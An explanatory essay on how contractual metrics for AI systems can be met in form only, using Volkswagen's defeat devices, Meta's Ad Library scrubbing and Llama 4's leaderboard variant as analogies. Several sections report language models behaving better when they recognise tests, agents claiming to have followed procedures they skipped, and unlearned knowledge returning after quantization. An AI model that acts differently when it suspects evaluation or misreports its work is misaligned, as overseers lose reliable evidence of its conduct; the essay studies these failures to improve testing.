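Zendesk's 72-hour wait catches customers who return to the same conversation with the same problem, but not those who telephone instead. Its language model can recognise an answer that plainly missed the question, but its only input is the conversation, which doesn't show whether a refund the agent said was on its way actually arrived. The retailer could check by matching the 500 silent customers against its refund records and telephone logs for the following week, and pay only for those whose problems were resolved.

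## Behaving well only where the measurement is made

Even when a contract carefully defines a wrong answer or a solved problem, the measurement usually covers only part of what the system does. The retailer's vendor tests its chatbot on 1,000 questions a quarter, while customers might ask it 250,000. Suppose a better language model would bring the error rate under the 2% cap but cost an extra 18 cents per answer. The vendor would pay an extra $45,000 a quarter to use it for every customer, but could get the same score for $180 by using it only for the test.

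A contractor can take the cheaper option only if it can tell measured conditions from unmeasured ones. Sometimes its staff know the difference because they run the test or know where the measurer will look, and sometimes the product can detect it. In both cases the measurer's figure may be accurate for the conditions it covers, so a larger sample from the same conditions won't reveal the problem.

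### Volkswagen's diesel engines

The best-documented case concerns cars. To sell a car model in the United States, a manufacturer needs a certificate from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) that the model meets limits on pollutants such as nitrogen oxides (NOx), which contribute to smog and respiratory illness. The manufacturer measures emissions in a laboratory by running the car through a published sequence of speeds on a set of rollers called a dynamometer.

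Volkswagen pleaded guilty in 2017 to deceiving US regulators about diesel emissions tests. According to the statement of facts it agreed with the US Department of Justice, supervisors realised in about 2006 that they could not design a diesel engine that would both meet the new US limit and attract enough buyers, so they had engineers write software that recognised when a car was being tested. The car met the limit during a test, then switched to much weaker emissions controls on the road. According to EPA's notice of violation, quoted in Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*, the software sensed the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed, how long the engine had been running, and air pressure.

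In the larger 3.0-litre engines, full emissions controls would have used more of the fluid that breaks down NOx, which meant a bigger tank, a smaller boot and more frequent servicing. In the 2.0-litre cars, they strained the exhaust system. Parts began to fail in customers' cars in 2012, and engineers suspected that the software was leaving some cars in test mode on ordinary roads. They reprogrammed the cars to start in road mode and added a check for movement of the steering wheel, which nobody turns during a test on rollers. Volkswagen later installed this update in cars it had already sold and told regulators and customers that it was an improvement.

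The discovery began after the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a non-profit research group, found high emissions from diesel cars in Europe and suspected that European tests were weaker than American ones. It paid West Virginia University to measure emissions from three diesel cars on American roads. *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014) describes how the researchers fitted the cars with portable instruments and drove them over five routes in California. Scientific American identifies the cars as a Volkswagen Jetta, a Volkswagen Passat and a BMW X5.

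The limit was about 0.043 grams of NOx per kilometre. In a regulator's laboratory, the Jetta emitted 0.022 grams and the Passat 0.016. On the road, the Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the limit, or roughly 30 to 70 times its laboratory result, and the Passat emitted 5 to 20 times the limit. The BMW stayed at or below the limit except on a hilly rural route, where it emitted about ten times the limit. The laboratory test included a cold start, when NOx emissions are usually higher, while the road trips began with warm engines, which should have made the road results lower.

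The gap did not prove that anyone had cheated. Thompson and colleagues had tested only three cars and limited their conclusions to them. The BMW's results showed that hills affected emissions, and the Jetta's emissions rose further whenever it burned soot off its particle filter. The Passat averaged six times the limit on a trip of nearly 4,000 kilometres but met it on flat stretches at a steady speed. Volkswagen took advantage of this uncertainty for more than a year, giving the California Air Resources Board false explanations, including driving patterns and technical faults, and offering repairs that did not fix the real cause.

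The regulators ran more tests of their own and threatened not to certify the 2016 models. In August 2015 a Volkswagen employee, disobeying his supervisors, told them that some cars treated emissions differently on the test rollers and on the road. The company formally admitted to the software two weeks later. The explanation came 15 months after the suspicious gap was found, and getting it had required both the regulators' power to stop future sales and the employee's disobedience.

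The first notice, announced in the California Air Resources Board's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*, covered about 482,000 cars. EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* gives a final count of about 590,000, including cars with larger engines. The 2.0-litre cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted NOx and the 3.0-litre cars up to nine times. Volkswagen agreed to pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty and $1.5 billion in civil settlements. A separate, earlier settlement over the 2.0-litre cars, listed in EPA's *Announcements for Volkswagen Violations*, was worth up to $14.7 billion.

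Before Volkswagen, seven makers of truck engines settled similar charges in 1998 for more than a billion dollars, according to Scientific American. The problem may have been much wider in Europe. The ICCT later reviewed tests of European diesel cars built before road testing began there in 2017, and found "suspicious" NOx levels in 77% to 100% of the tests and vehicle averages. However, the ICCT set the threshold itself, and a high reading is weaker evidence than an admission.

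Volkswagen's laboratory figures were true measurements, so if the law had set only a numerical limit, the company could have argued that its cars met it. But US law also banned "defeat devices". These are, roughly, design features that make emissions controls less effective in conditions a driver can reasonably expect, unless the official test substantially covers those conditions or the feature is needed to start the engine or protect the car from damage. Manufacturers also had to disclose and justify any feature that adjusted the controls. The purchasing rules for language models described earlier have no equivalent ban.

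### Running the regulator's searches first

Volkswagen needed software that could recognise a test, but staff who know how a regulator checks on them don't. Reuters' *Meta created ‘playbook’ to fend off pressure to crack down on scammers* (2026), first published on 31 December 2025, draws on internal company documents to describe how Meta prepared for informal checks by the Japanese government.

In 2024 Japanese officials were unhappy about the number of scam ads on Facebook and Instagram, many of which promoted fake investments or used AI-generated celebrity endorsements. Meta feared that Japan would require it to verify the identity of every advertiser. Its staff noticed that officials were judging the company by searching its Ad Library, a public database of the ads on its platforms. Unlike in the housing-ad case, no contract or settlement set a numerical target, but officials were still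 measuring Meta by the scam ads their searches found, and a costly new rule was the likely consequence if they found too many.

Meta's staff identified the keywords and celebrity names that people in Japan most often used to find scam ads. They ran the same searches repeatedly and deleted the ads that looked fraudulent. Within a few months, a memo reported fewer than 100 such ads in a week and none in the last four days. A prominent member of the ruling party said publicly that fraudulent ads were already decreasing, and Japan did not introduce the verification rule.

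Meta then used the method in other countries. Staff compiled keyword lists for each one, meant to "mimic what regulators may search for". Meta also made the Ad Library show only active ads by default, which hid scams it had already blocked, and had its systems recheck every ad that appeared in a new search. According to the documents, the aim was to make problem content "not findable" for "regulators, investigators and journalists".

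Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, replied that this was not misleading, because staff removed the ads from Meta's platforms as well as from the library, so fewer scam ads in the library meant fewer on the platforms. He added that user reports of scams had fallen by 50% in the past year. In an earlier article in the same series, Stone claimed a 58% fall worldwide over 18 months.

The first part of the reply is correct. Every deletion removed a real scam ad, whereas passing the test did not make Volkswagen's cars any cleaner on the road. But officials could no longer tell from the searches how common scam ads were. Suppose a country has 10,000 scam ads, and officials' usual searches would find 500 of them. If Meta deletes those 500, the officials see a fall of 100%, while the true fall is 5%. Officials would have learned far more by searching for keywords that Meta could not predict.

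User reports are better evidence because users don't find ads by searching for an official's keywords. But Meta counts the reports itself, and a global total combines the effects of many measures and depends on people bothering to report. According to the earlier article, Meta's safety staff estimated in 2023 that the company ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of valid reports about scammers sending messages. Those reports weren't about ads, but users who get no response may stop reporting either kind of scam. A fall in reports could therefore mean fewer scams, less faith in reporting, or both.

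### Taiwan's rule and the countries next to it

A 2023 law in Taiwan required platforms to verify advertisers of financial products. Regulators were dissatisfied with Meta's progress and extended the duty to all advertisers. Reuters found that Meta's staff expected a fine of $180,000 for every unverified scam ad. The staff calculated that the fines would exceed the company's total profit in Taiwan, and Meta verified its advertisers.

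Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs told Reuters that, by its own figures, investment scam ads fell by 96% and impersonation scam ads by 94% over about a year. The ministry had also introduced an AI system to scan Meta's ads, a website for public reports and partnerships to detect scams. Meta's tests found that verification immediately reduced scam ads by up to 29% in the markets that had it. The two sets of figures may cover different ads and periods, so they don't necessarily conflict, but they suggest that verification alone did not cause the whole fall.

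A small independent test shows that the rule made a difference. In November 2025 the Reuters reporter Jeff Horwitz bought Facebook and Instagram ads promising returns of 10% a week. Meta's system blocked him from advertising in Taiwan and Singapore, which both require verification, but the ads reached more than 20,000 people in the United States, Europe, India and Brazil.

His experience also shows the rule's main weakness. Scammers often choose several countries for the same ad. When Meta blocked an unverified advertiser in Taiwan, its algorithms showed the ad more often elsewhere, and Meta recovered much of the lost revenue. Meta's staff wrote that the harm would also move to other countries. This required no planning, because an advertising system that looks for the best available audience will spend the budget in the countries that remain.

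Whether the target succeeded depends on whose losses count. Taiwan's government wanted to protect people in Taiwan, and the available evidence suggests it did. If the goal is less fraud overall, the ministry's percentages overstate the gain, because they leave out any extra ads shown in other countries. Reuters does not report how many there were. A buyer of an AI system can face a smaller version of this problem if it sets a target for one department and the vendor moves its best staff or best model there from the others.

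### Testing one version and delivering another

A contractor can also send the measurer a different product from the one customers get. This happened publicly in April 2025, when Meta released its Llama 4 language models. Meta announced that one of them, Maverick, had scored 1417 on LMArena (also called Chatbot Arena), then a very influential chatbot ranking. The score was enough for second place, but it belonged to an "experimental chat version", which was not the version that developers could download.

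On LMArena, a visitor types a request, receives answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. A statistical method called the Bradley–Terry model turns the votes into scores. If models A and B have scores of *a* and *b*, the chance that a voter prefers A, leaving ties aside, is

1 / (1 + 10^((*b* − *a*)/400)).

A lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the votes, and a lead of 20 points about 53%.

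Meta had mentioned the experimental version in its announcement, so it did not conceal the difference completely. But LMArena changed its policies and said Meta should have made it clearer that this was a customised model, optimised for human preference. TechCrunch reported that the downloadable version came 32nd when LMArena added it. Meta said it experimented with many custom variants, and denied a separate rumour that it had trained the models on test questions. In January 2026 Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, told the *Financial Times* that the Llama 4 results had been "fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks.

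Voters did like the experimental version, but a developer who chose Maverick because of its ranking would have received a different version. The March draft of GSA's clause addressed this problem by providing for testing of the version that the government's own users had. A private buyer could get similar protection by having someone other than the vendor test the live service.

Soon afterwards, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) showed that Llama 4 was part of a broader pattern. The study examined about two million votes and found that LMArena had let some companies test many unreleased versions of their models privately and publish only the score they preferred. Meta had tested 27 versions on the main leaderboard before releasing Llama 4, and Google had tested 10 between January and March 2025. The study found no private tests by academic laboratories, and no guarantee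 that a model on the leaderboard matched the one sold under that name.

Choosing the best of many scores produces the regressional effect described earlier. To measure it, the researchers submitted two identical copies of one model without telling LMArena. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of roughly 20 points. If that is the usual 95% margin, two identical models would differ by at least 17 points about a quarter of the time, and the best of 27 identical copies would, by luck, score about 20 points too high on average.

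Real developers submit different versions of a model, not identical copies. When Singh and colleagues submitted two versions of a larger model, they scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between. Some of that gap is probably real, so picking the higher-scoring version partly means picking the one voters prefer. The researchers also simulated the practice. It clearly raises scores, but the size of the gain is unclear because they report about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and, inconsistently, about 50 points from 20 versions in another.

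A higher score can also reflect training for this audience. Companies that test more models collect more of the visitors' requests, and Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of them. When Singh and colleagues trained a model on different mixtures of data, raising the share of LMArena data from zero to 70% increased its win rate on ArenaHard, an automated test built from similar requests, from 23.5% to 49.9%. It brought only limited benefits on other tasks.

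LMArena disputed much of this. It replied that all companies were welcome to submit models, that a company choosing to test more often was not unfair to others, and that scores for unreleased models would be of little use because people could not try those models. It also objected that ArenaHard uses an AI judge instead of human votes. That last objection is fair, although the researchers cite a correlation of 98.6% between the two rankings. The objection about unreleased models is weaker, because readers cannot judge a released model's score without knowing how many versions the company tried. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard, and they disclosed this.

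### When a language model can tell that it is being tested

In the Volkswagen, Meta Ad Library and Llama 4 cases, people decided to treat what was measured differently from the rest. A language model may behave differently under test without anyone at the vendor deciding that it should, because it may be able to tell that it is being tested. This ability is called evaluation awareness. Test questions often look artificial, for example because they have unusually tidy details, an obvious moral dilemma or a clear right answer, and models' pre-training data includes a great deal about AI testing.

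The most direct way to measure whether models can distinguish tests from real use is to ask them. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Joe Needham and colleagues collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 sources, some from tests and some from real use, and had models judge which were which. They scored the models by AUC, the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen piece of real use, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect judgement. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83, compared with 0.92 for a simple human baseline. Models did better on agentic tasks, in which they take a series of actions, than on ordinary chat.

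Researchers also read the reasoning that many models write before they answer, because asking a model whether a transcript is a test does not reveal whether it would have wondered about this unprompted. Anthropic (2025) reported in its system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 that the model voiced suspicions of being tested in about 13% of transcripts from an automated audit. Such counts are hard to interpret, because a model can recognise a test without writing anything about it, and a suspicion it does write down need not change its behaviour.

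For a behavioural target, it matters whether a model behaves differently when it recognises a test. The best way to find out is to alter that recognition and observe the model's behaviour. Bronson Schoen and colleagues did this in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), a joint project of OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models for deception. They trained OpenAI's o3 model not to take covert actions, such as secretly withholding relevant information from its user. The rate of these actions across their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the model's written reasoning often mentioned being tested, and the researchers found causal evidence that it took fewer covert actions when it believed this than when it did not. They could not rule out that some of the improvement came from the model recognising the tests.

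Anthropic researchers found patterns of activity inside Claude Sonnet 4.5 associated with recognising a test. When they suppressed these patterns, the model behaved worse in some cases. This is good evidence that test results can depend on whether the model recognises the test, although suppressing internal activity may also disturb a model in other ways.

By early 2026 the problem was limiting what outside testers could conclude. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) records that Apollo Research saw no egregious misbehaviour in preliminary testing, but that the model very often mentioned that it was being tested. Apollo did not think it could learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments.

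A small calculation shows how this weakens a contractual test. Suppose a model breaks a rule in 1% of conversations it takes for tests and 10% of those it takes for real. It recognises 80% of tests, and mistakes 10% of real conversations for tests. The violation rate in testing is

0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 10% = 2.8%,

and in real use it is

0.1 × 1% + 0.9 × 10% = 9.1%.

The model would meet a 3% cap in testing, where it breaks the rule 2.8% of the time, but break it three times as often with customers. Running 100 times as many tests would only measure the rate in testing more precisely. The earlier calculation, that about 300,000 patient summaries without an error would support an error rate of 1 in 100,000, also applies only if the tested summaries are a fair sample of real ones.

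The gap depends on how much the model's behaviour changes when it believes it is being tested, and on how much more often it believes this in tests than in real conversations. If the model broke the rule equally often whatever it believed, recognising tests would do no harm. If it also took 80% of real conversations for tests, its violation rate would be 2.8% in both settings. A high AUC or a high count of suspicious remarks therefore doesn't show by itself that a test result is wrong. The studies by Schoen and colleagues and by Anthropic are more worrying because they link recognition to behaviour, but neither measured how large the gap was in ordinary use.

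A vendor could honestly certify that it had built no equivalent of Volkswagen's software and still deliver a model that behaves better in tests than in use. The Volkswagen investigators eventually had emails and a function that engineers had written to change the car's behaviour during tests. In a language model, the difference in behaviour may be spread across billions of weights, with no record of anyone asking for it.

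For common failures, the retailer can do what the West Virginia researchers did and measure the product in use. Scoring 1,000 randomly chosen customer conversations by the same rules as the test would easily distinguish 9.1% from 2.8%. This works less well for rare and dangerous behaviour, such as an AI agent sabotaging a computer system. The buyer wants to rule that out before putting the agent into use, when most of the available evidence comes from tests.

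## Changing what a model says without changing how it decides

A target can also fail when a system behaves the same in tests and in use. Suppose the retailer lets its chatbot decide refund claims as well as answer questions. It wants the chatbot to treat customers equally, so the contract requires an automatic grader to find the replies equally polite and equally free of stereotypes for every group. At first the chatbot is curt with customers who write in a dialect and approves 60% of their claims, compared with 70% of equally good claims from customers who write in standard English. The vendor adds an output filter that rewrites every reply in the same warm tone. The grader then finds no difference between the groups, but the approval rates are still 60% and 70%.

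The filter cannot affect the decision because it acts afterwards. A system prompt acts earlier and could affect it, but an instruction such as "never comment on how a customer writes" concerns only the reply. The effect of fine-tuning is harder to predict, because it changes the weights that produce both the words and the decisions. If the reward depends only on wording, training will favour any change that improves the wording. Some of those changes may also make the decisions fairer, but the reward doesn't select for that. Most of the evidence on how often they do comes from studies of racial and gender bias.

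### Race by name and race by dialect

In a matched-guise experiment, people hear recordings in different dialects or languages and judge the speakers' characters. Valentin Hofmann and colleagues adapted this sociolinguistic technique for language models in a 2024 *Nature* study. They gave models pairs of texts with the same meaning, one in Standard American English ("I am so happy") and one in African American English ("I be so happy"), and measured how much probability each model assigned to adjectives describing the writer. Because the meaning stayed the same, they could attribute any difference to the dialect.

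The preprint *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024) reports that newer language models produced mostly favourable adjectives when researchers mentioned Black people explicitly. When dialect was the only clue to race, the models became more likely to produce adjectives such as "lazy" and "stupid". The preprint describes these covert stereotypes as more negative than any that experiments had recorded in people. The models also matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs. In a hypothetical trial where the only evidence was a text by the defendant, they convicted 68.7% of defendants who wrote in African American English and 62.1% of those who wrote in Standard American English.

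Hofmann and colleagues also compared models from before and after reinforcement learning with human feedback. The overt stereotypes became much more favourable, but the covert ones did not improve. They concluded that this training teaches models to "superficially conceal" racism. The comparison does not fully support that conclusion, because the versions differed in more than human feedback. The conviction task was also unrealistic, since courts do not convict people on the basis of one short text. Still, a metric based on questions that mention race would have recorded a large improvement even though one based on dialect would have recorded none.

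Those models are now several generations old, and there is little direct replication. *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (2026), which extends the method to varieties such as Nigerian English, describes Hofmann's as still the only study of covert dialect bias at the level of probabilities. Other recent work uses different measures. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) had models rate the writers of paired tweets, first separately and then together, and found more bias when they were rated together. *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models* (2026) tested three models from 2024. Their texts still contained stereotypes about African Americans' upbringing but expressed them "in an extremely positive manner", so a grader that scored only tone would have missed them.

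### Passing an explicit bias test

Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, first gave GPT-4 three standard bias tests. On questions where a model might guess from a stereotype, GPT-4 correctly answered 98% of the time that there was not enough information. It wrote about different social groups with similar sentiment, and its answers on 70 yes-or-no decisions hardly varied with the person's group. GPT-4 would have met a contractual target based on any of these tests.

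They then adapted the Implicit Association Test, which measures how quickly people pair social groups with good or bad words. A model receives a shuffled list of words and must write one of two labels after each. For gender and science, the score is

(share of "girl" words that are humanities) + (share of "boy" words that are sciences) − 1.

A balanced response scores 0 and a completely stereotyped one scores 1. In one response, GPT-4 paired "girl" with seven subjects, five of them humanities, and "boy" with seven, five of them sciences, for a score of 5/7 + 5/7 − 1 = 0.43. On a similar list about race, it paired all eight pleasant words with "white" and all eight unpleasant words with "black", which scores 1. Across eight models, Bai and colleagues found bias on 19 of 21 stereotypes.

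The same models also made biased choices. After writing short profiles of a Black and a White job candidate, GPT-4 was more likely to recommend the Black candidate for a secretarial job and the White candidate for an executive one. These effects were weaker than the word associations. The reported test statistic, 36.25 on about 26,500 decisions, implies that the models made the stereotypical choice at most about 61% of the time, compared with 50% for an unbiased model.

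The tasks also required the models to divide things between two groups, which many real systems never do. In an earlier version of the study, *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models* (2024), GPT-4 showed less bias when it did not compare candidates. A recruiter that has a model score applicants one at a time may therefore see less bias than one that has it choose between two.

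In *Aligned but Blind*, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation for the gap between the two kinds of test. They argue that models trained to avoid racist answers often fail to represent race internally when a text mentions it only ambiguously, as with the words "black" and "white", so the models don't apply what they learned about avoiding racism. If they are right, training on explicit questions could make covert bias worse, much as a company that refuses to record its customers' race cannot notice that it treats them differently.

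A replication on newer models had mixed results. In *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, Apsel and Jones (2026) used the 15 stereotypes that had shown consistent bias and ran each test 50 times. They compared models that answered immediately with models that first wrote out their reasoning.

| Model family | Average bias score without reasoning | With reasoning |
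|---|---|---|
| GPT | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| Claude | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| Gemini | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Llama | 0.46 | 0.46 |

Some bias remained in every model family, but reasoning removed more than two thirds of it in two of them. The GPT result is less certain because it compares two different models, GPT-4.1 and o3. Reasoning did not reduce associations unrelated to social groups, so it did not make the models more careful in general. They may have detected a test of stereotypes and corrected for it, in which case the improvement might not extend to decisions where the stereotype is less obvious. Reasoning also costs money, so a vendor might switch it on only for the bias test.

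Studies of hiring show that a result can depend on which decision the tester looks at. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) gave models identical résumés under men's and women's names. The models rated the women as better qualified and were up to three times as likely to hire them, but recommended paying them less, in some cases about 89 cents for each dollar paid to a man. A contract with a target only for the hiring rate would not cover this pay gap.

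Later models, however, do not always have the old bias. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, audited 14 models with 24,024 paired postings each. The only model from 2023 favoured White applicants by 2.12 percentage points, but the gap reversed in later generations. So something in development changed the decisions as well as the wording, although a reversed gap is not equal treatment either. Hofmann's results therefore do not establish that a current model with polite answers makes prejudiced decisions. The buyer has to test the decision itself. *BiasLab* (2026), which measures models' responses to paired statements about the workplace, also warns that such responses do not describe behaviour "inside a hiring workflow".

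### Blocking exact copies

Language models sometimes reproduce passages from their training text, which can infringe copyright or reveal personal information. An obvious remedy is a filter that blocks any long run of words that also appears in the training text. The filter takes little compute, and anyone can check it by searching for matches.

For *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (2022), Daphne Ippolito and colleagues built a filter to stop language models from reproducing memorised text exactly. It blocked every exact copy, but the models still produced near-copies with small changes in wording, spacing or punctuation. The filter intervenes only when the next word would complete a match. The model then uses its second choice for that word and may carry on with the memorised passage.

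Suppose a contract forbids reproducing any run of ten words from a publisher's articles. A chatbot that changes every tenth word of a 100-word passage meets this target, because no matching run is longer than nine words, but it still reproduces 90 of the 100 words. A telephone number written with dots instead of hyphens would also get past an exact-match filter, and a stranger could still call it.

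Text can infringe copyright or breach privacy without being an exact copy, so a metric that counts only exact matches misses some violations. Counting near-copies would catch more of them. Ippolito and colleagues proposed a similarity score for this purpose, but any such score needs a cut-off, and lowering the cut-off to catch more near-copies starts to flag common phrases and legitimate quotations.

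### Whether unlearning removes knowledge

Unlearning is further training meant to make a model lose particular knowledge, such as the contents of a book or information useful for making a weapon. A buyer could set a target such as a score no higher than 25% on a test with four options per question, which is what guessing would achieve. A model might score 25% because it has lost the knowledge, or because it has been trained not to use knowledge it still has.

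Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger examined whether unlearning removes knowledge from a model or only hides it in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024). They applied unlearning to a set of facts, retrained the model on some of them, and tested it on others that could not be inferred from the first group. The model recovered 88% of its original accuracy. Since the retraining had not supplied the tested facts, much of that knowledge must have stayed in the weights.

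Unlearned knowledge can also come back without anyone trying to recover it. Customers often compress a model by rounding its weights so that it runs on cheaper hardware. Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues found in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2025) that models kept an average of 21% of the supposedly forgotten knowledge after unlearning designed to preserve their other abilities, and 83% after heavy rounding. Unlearning had changed the weights so little that rounding largely reversed it. A vendor could therefore honestly certify the full-size model, and a customer could restore much of the knowledge by compressing the model for installation.

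Methods that use more computation do better. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025), by Bruce Lee and colleagues, trains a fresh or partly scrambled model to imitate the outputs of one that has been through unlearning. Those outputs lack the suppressed knowledge, so the new model has little chance to learn it, and it resisted retraining much better than the unlearned model did. Developers can also leave the material out of pre-training. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien and colleagues left out text related to biological threats, and their models withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training on the subject. But the models could still use such information if a user put it in the prompt.

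Suppressing a model's knowledge may be enough for a customer who only needs a chatbot to stop reciting a novel. It is much less adequate when the customer receives the weights or plans to fine-tune the model, because the knowledge can return after the vendor's test.

### Saying that a procedure was followed

Some buyers care about both the result of an AI system's work and how the system does it. An auditor, for example, may need an AI agent to open every file, not just produce a convincing summary. Shin (2026), in *The Compliance Gap*, compared what agents wrote about their work with logs of the commands they issued. The compliance gap is the percentage of sessions in which the agent claimed to follow the procedure minus the percentage in which it did.

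In the main experiment, six models each had 50 files to check. In all ten of its default sessions, Claude Sonnet 4 agreed to follow the procedure but then used a single batch command instead. None of the six models read the files individually in any of the 60 default sessions.

These zeros do not necessarily show disobedience. Shin gives the default request as just "check these files". If no other instruction came with it, a batch command broke no rule, although a claim to have read each file individually would still be false. When the request explicitly banned batch reading, four of the six models complied 90% to 100% of the time. GPT-4o never did, and Llama 3.3 70B complied 10% of the time. In another experiment, one correction during the session fixed the problem in all 30 default sessions. Removing the batch tool raised compliance from zero to about 75%.

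Compliance also varied greatly with the task. Agents recorded a reason for each decision 97% of the time, but found and masked personal data before starting an analysis only 4% of the time. Shin attributes the difference to training with human feedback, which rewards text. A written reason is text, but masking data first leaves little trace in the answer. This explanation fits Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory about measurable and unmeasurable tasks, but it is still a hypothesis because the experiments did not vary how the main models had been trained.

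Shin also asked nine non-expert volunteers to judge 29 sessions from the agents' text alone. They agreed only slightly, with a kappa of 0.13, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. By majority vote, they recognised none of the 15 sessions in which the agent had complied. A reader who distrusted every session would get the same result, so this may reflect general suspicion as much as an inability to tell the sessions apart. Six language models judging the same sessions were right 40% to 53% of the time on average. Shin counts that as better than chance, but answering "compliant" every time would have scored 15 out of 29, or 52%.

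The raters probably couldn't tell, though 29 sessions and nine volunteers are too few to say how experts would do. Shin also offers a proof that no reader, human or machine, could reliably detect the gap from text alone. The proof assumes that the part of an agent's behaviour not predicted by the text is statistically independent of the text, which is close to assuming the conclusion. In practice, text can reveal the gap, for instance if a report on 50 files misses an obvious error in one of them.

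Shin worked alone, and the percentages may not apply to newer agents because the six models date from 2024 and 2025. But counting file openings in a log is simple, and the result is hard to dispute. An auditor who needs each file opened should check the log rather than rely on the agent's assurance that it opened them.

### Reasons that contain no information

The reasons a model gives for a decision can also satisfy a rule in form only. In *Mechanical Enforcement for LLM Governance*, de la Chica Rodríguez and Martí-González (2026) gave Llama 3.1 70B a written bank policy and 300 invented cases, such as credit applications and fraud alerts. The model could approve a case, decline it, pass it to a superior or defer it, and had to explain its choice. A deferral is useful only if it tells the human reviewer what is missing. One of the model's deferrals said that the case needed further review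 "due to the complexity of the situation", which meets the requirement to give a reason but doesn't say what is missing.

By the researchers' measure, 27% of deferrals were empty in this way, but the model rarely deferred. The reported margin of error suggests there were about 11 deferrals, so 27% probably means three.

They then added fixed rules outside the model. If a case file was less than 15% complete, for example, a program deferred it and filled in a template that gave the exact figure and the threshold. These rules decided about a third of cases, and the share of empty deferrals fell to 7%. The drop was not statistically significant under normal conditions (adjusted *p* = 0.16), though it was when the researchers removed information from the files. Templates also received full marks automatically. About 41% of the deferrals that the model still wrote itself were empty, so the rules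 left it fewer cases to explain without improving its explanations.

The quality measure was meant to detect empty deferrals, but an empty deferral can pass it because it is a checklist of words and phrases. For example, "Specifically, the risk score is 0.62 and, due to this, the case should wait" would pass. It earns points for "specifically", for a number, for mentioning risk, for "due to" and for "should", but it leaves out what the reviewer should find out. A vendor with a contractual limit on empty deferrals could meet it the same day by adding these phrases to the system prompt.

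The study covers one older model and artificial cases. Both researchers work for the bank Santander, which has practical experience of such policies but also an interest in how regulators treat them. The study sensibly suggests taking clear-cut decisions away from the model, so that compliance no longer depends on how the model describes them.

### How vendors score political neutrality

Political neutrality is harder, because buyers see much of a model's politics through its wording. Anthropic and OpenAI both published tests of political neutrality in late 2025, shortly before M-26-04 told US agencies that they could ask vendors for the results of such tests.

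Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) uses 1,350 prompt pairs on 150 topics. A second model reads both answers to each pair and scores them in three ways:

- even-handedness, which is whether both answers are equally deep, engaged and well supported
- opposing perspectives, which is whether an answer acknowledges counterarguments
- refusals, which is whether the model declines to help

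On even-handedness, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5 scored much lower on opposing perspectives, at 46% and 28%. The same model could therefore meet or miss a contractual target depending on which score the contract used.

The grader, Claude Sonnet 4.5, was also one of the models under test. Anthropic checked it against other graders and reported that its individual judgements matched GPT-5's 92% of the time, which makes simple favouritism unlikely. Human raters agreed with each other only 85% of the time. The models may be more consistent than people, or they may share a narrower standard of balance.

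OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) uses about 500 questions, covering 100 topics with five phrasings each, from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. A grader model scores answers from 0 to 1 on five faults: presenting political opinions as the model's own, covering one side more fully, amplifying the user's slant, dismissing the user's view and refusing to engage. OpenAI reported that GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors, and that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's real answers showed signs of political bias. The last figure depends on how many conversations are about politics. If 1% are, then biased answers making up 0.01% of the total could be 1% of the political ones.

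A good score on these tests is useful because it shows that people on either side who ask for a summary or an argument on one of the listed topics will get similar help. For many users, that is all neutrality means. The score does not show that the answers are true, since two essays can be equally well written and both be wrong.

It also doesn't show how the model would treat the two sides when choosing between them. In both tests, the model answers one request at a time and never ranks anything. Suppose an agency uses a model to pick 20 of 100 grant proposals. A vendor could fine-tune the model on Anthropic's pairs, which are public, until it wrote perfectly matched essays. The model might still rank proposals lower if they mention a church or a trade union, and give a courteous, neutral reason for each rejection. The studies of race and dialect make this plausible, since bias there was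 often stronger in comparisons. They don't show that it happens with politics, and neither vendor's test would reveal it. The agency could check by submitting proposals that differ only in the applicant's political affiliation, as the hiring studies did with names.

OpenAI also left web search out of its test, so the test cannot show whether a model chooses sources from one side when it searches. Tests made up of single questions cannot detect whether a model drifts towards a user's views over a long conversation.

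### When the wording is what the buyer wanted

Some contracts only cover the words a system produces. If a broadcaster requires that its captioning system never add a slur, a filter that removes every slur meets the requirement, and the associations in the model's weights are irrelevant. The same is true of a duty to tell customers that they are talking to a machine, or a requirement to write at the reading level of a 12-year-old. It would be wrong to call this compliance in form only, because the buyer asked for nothing more.

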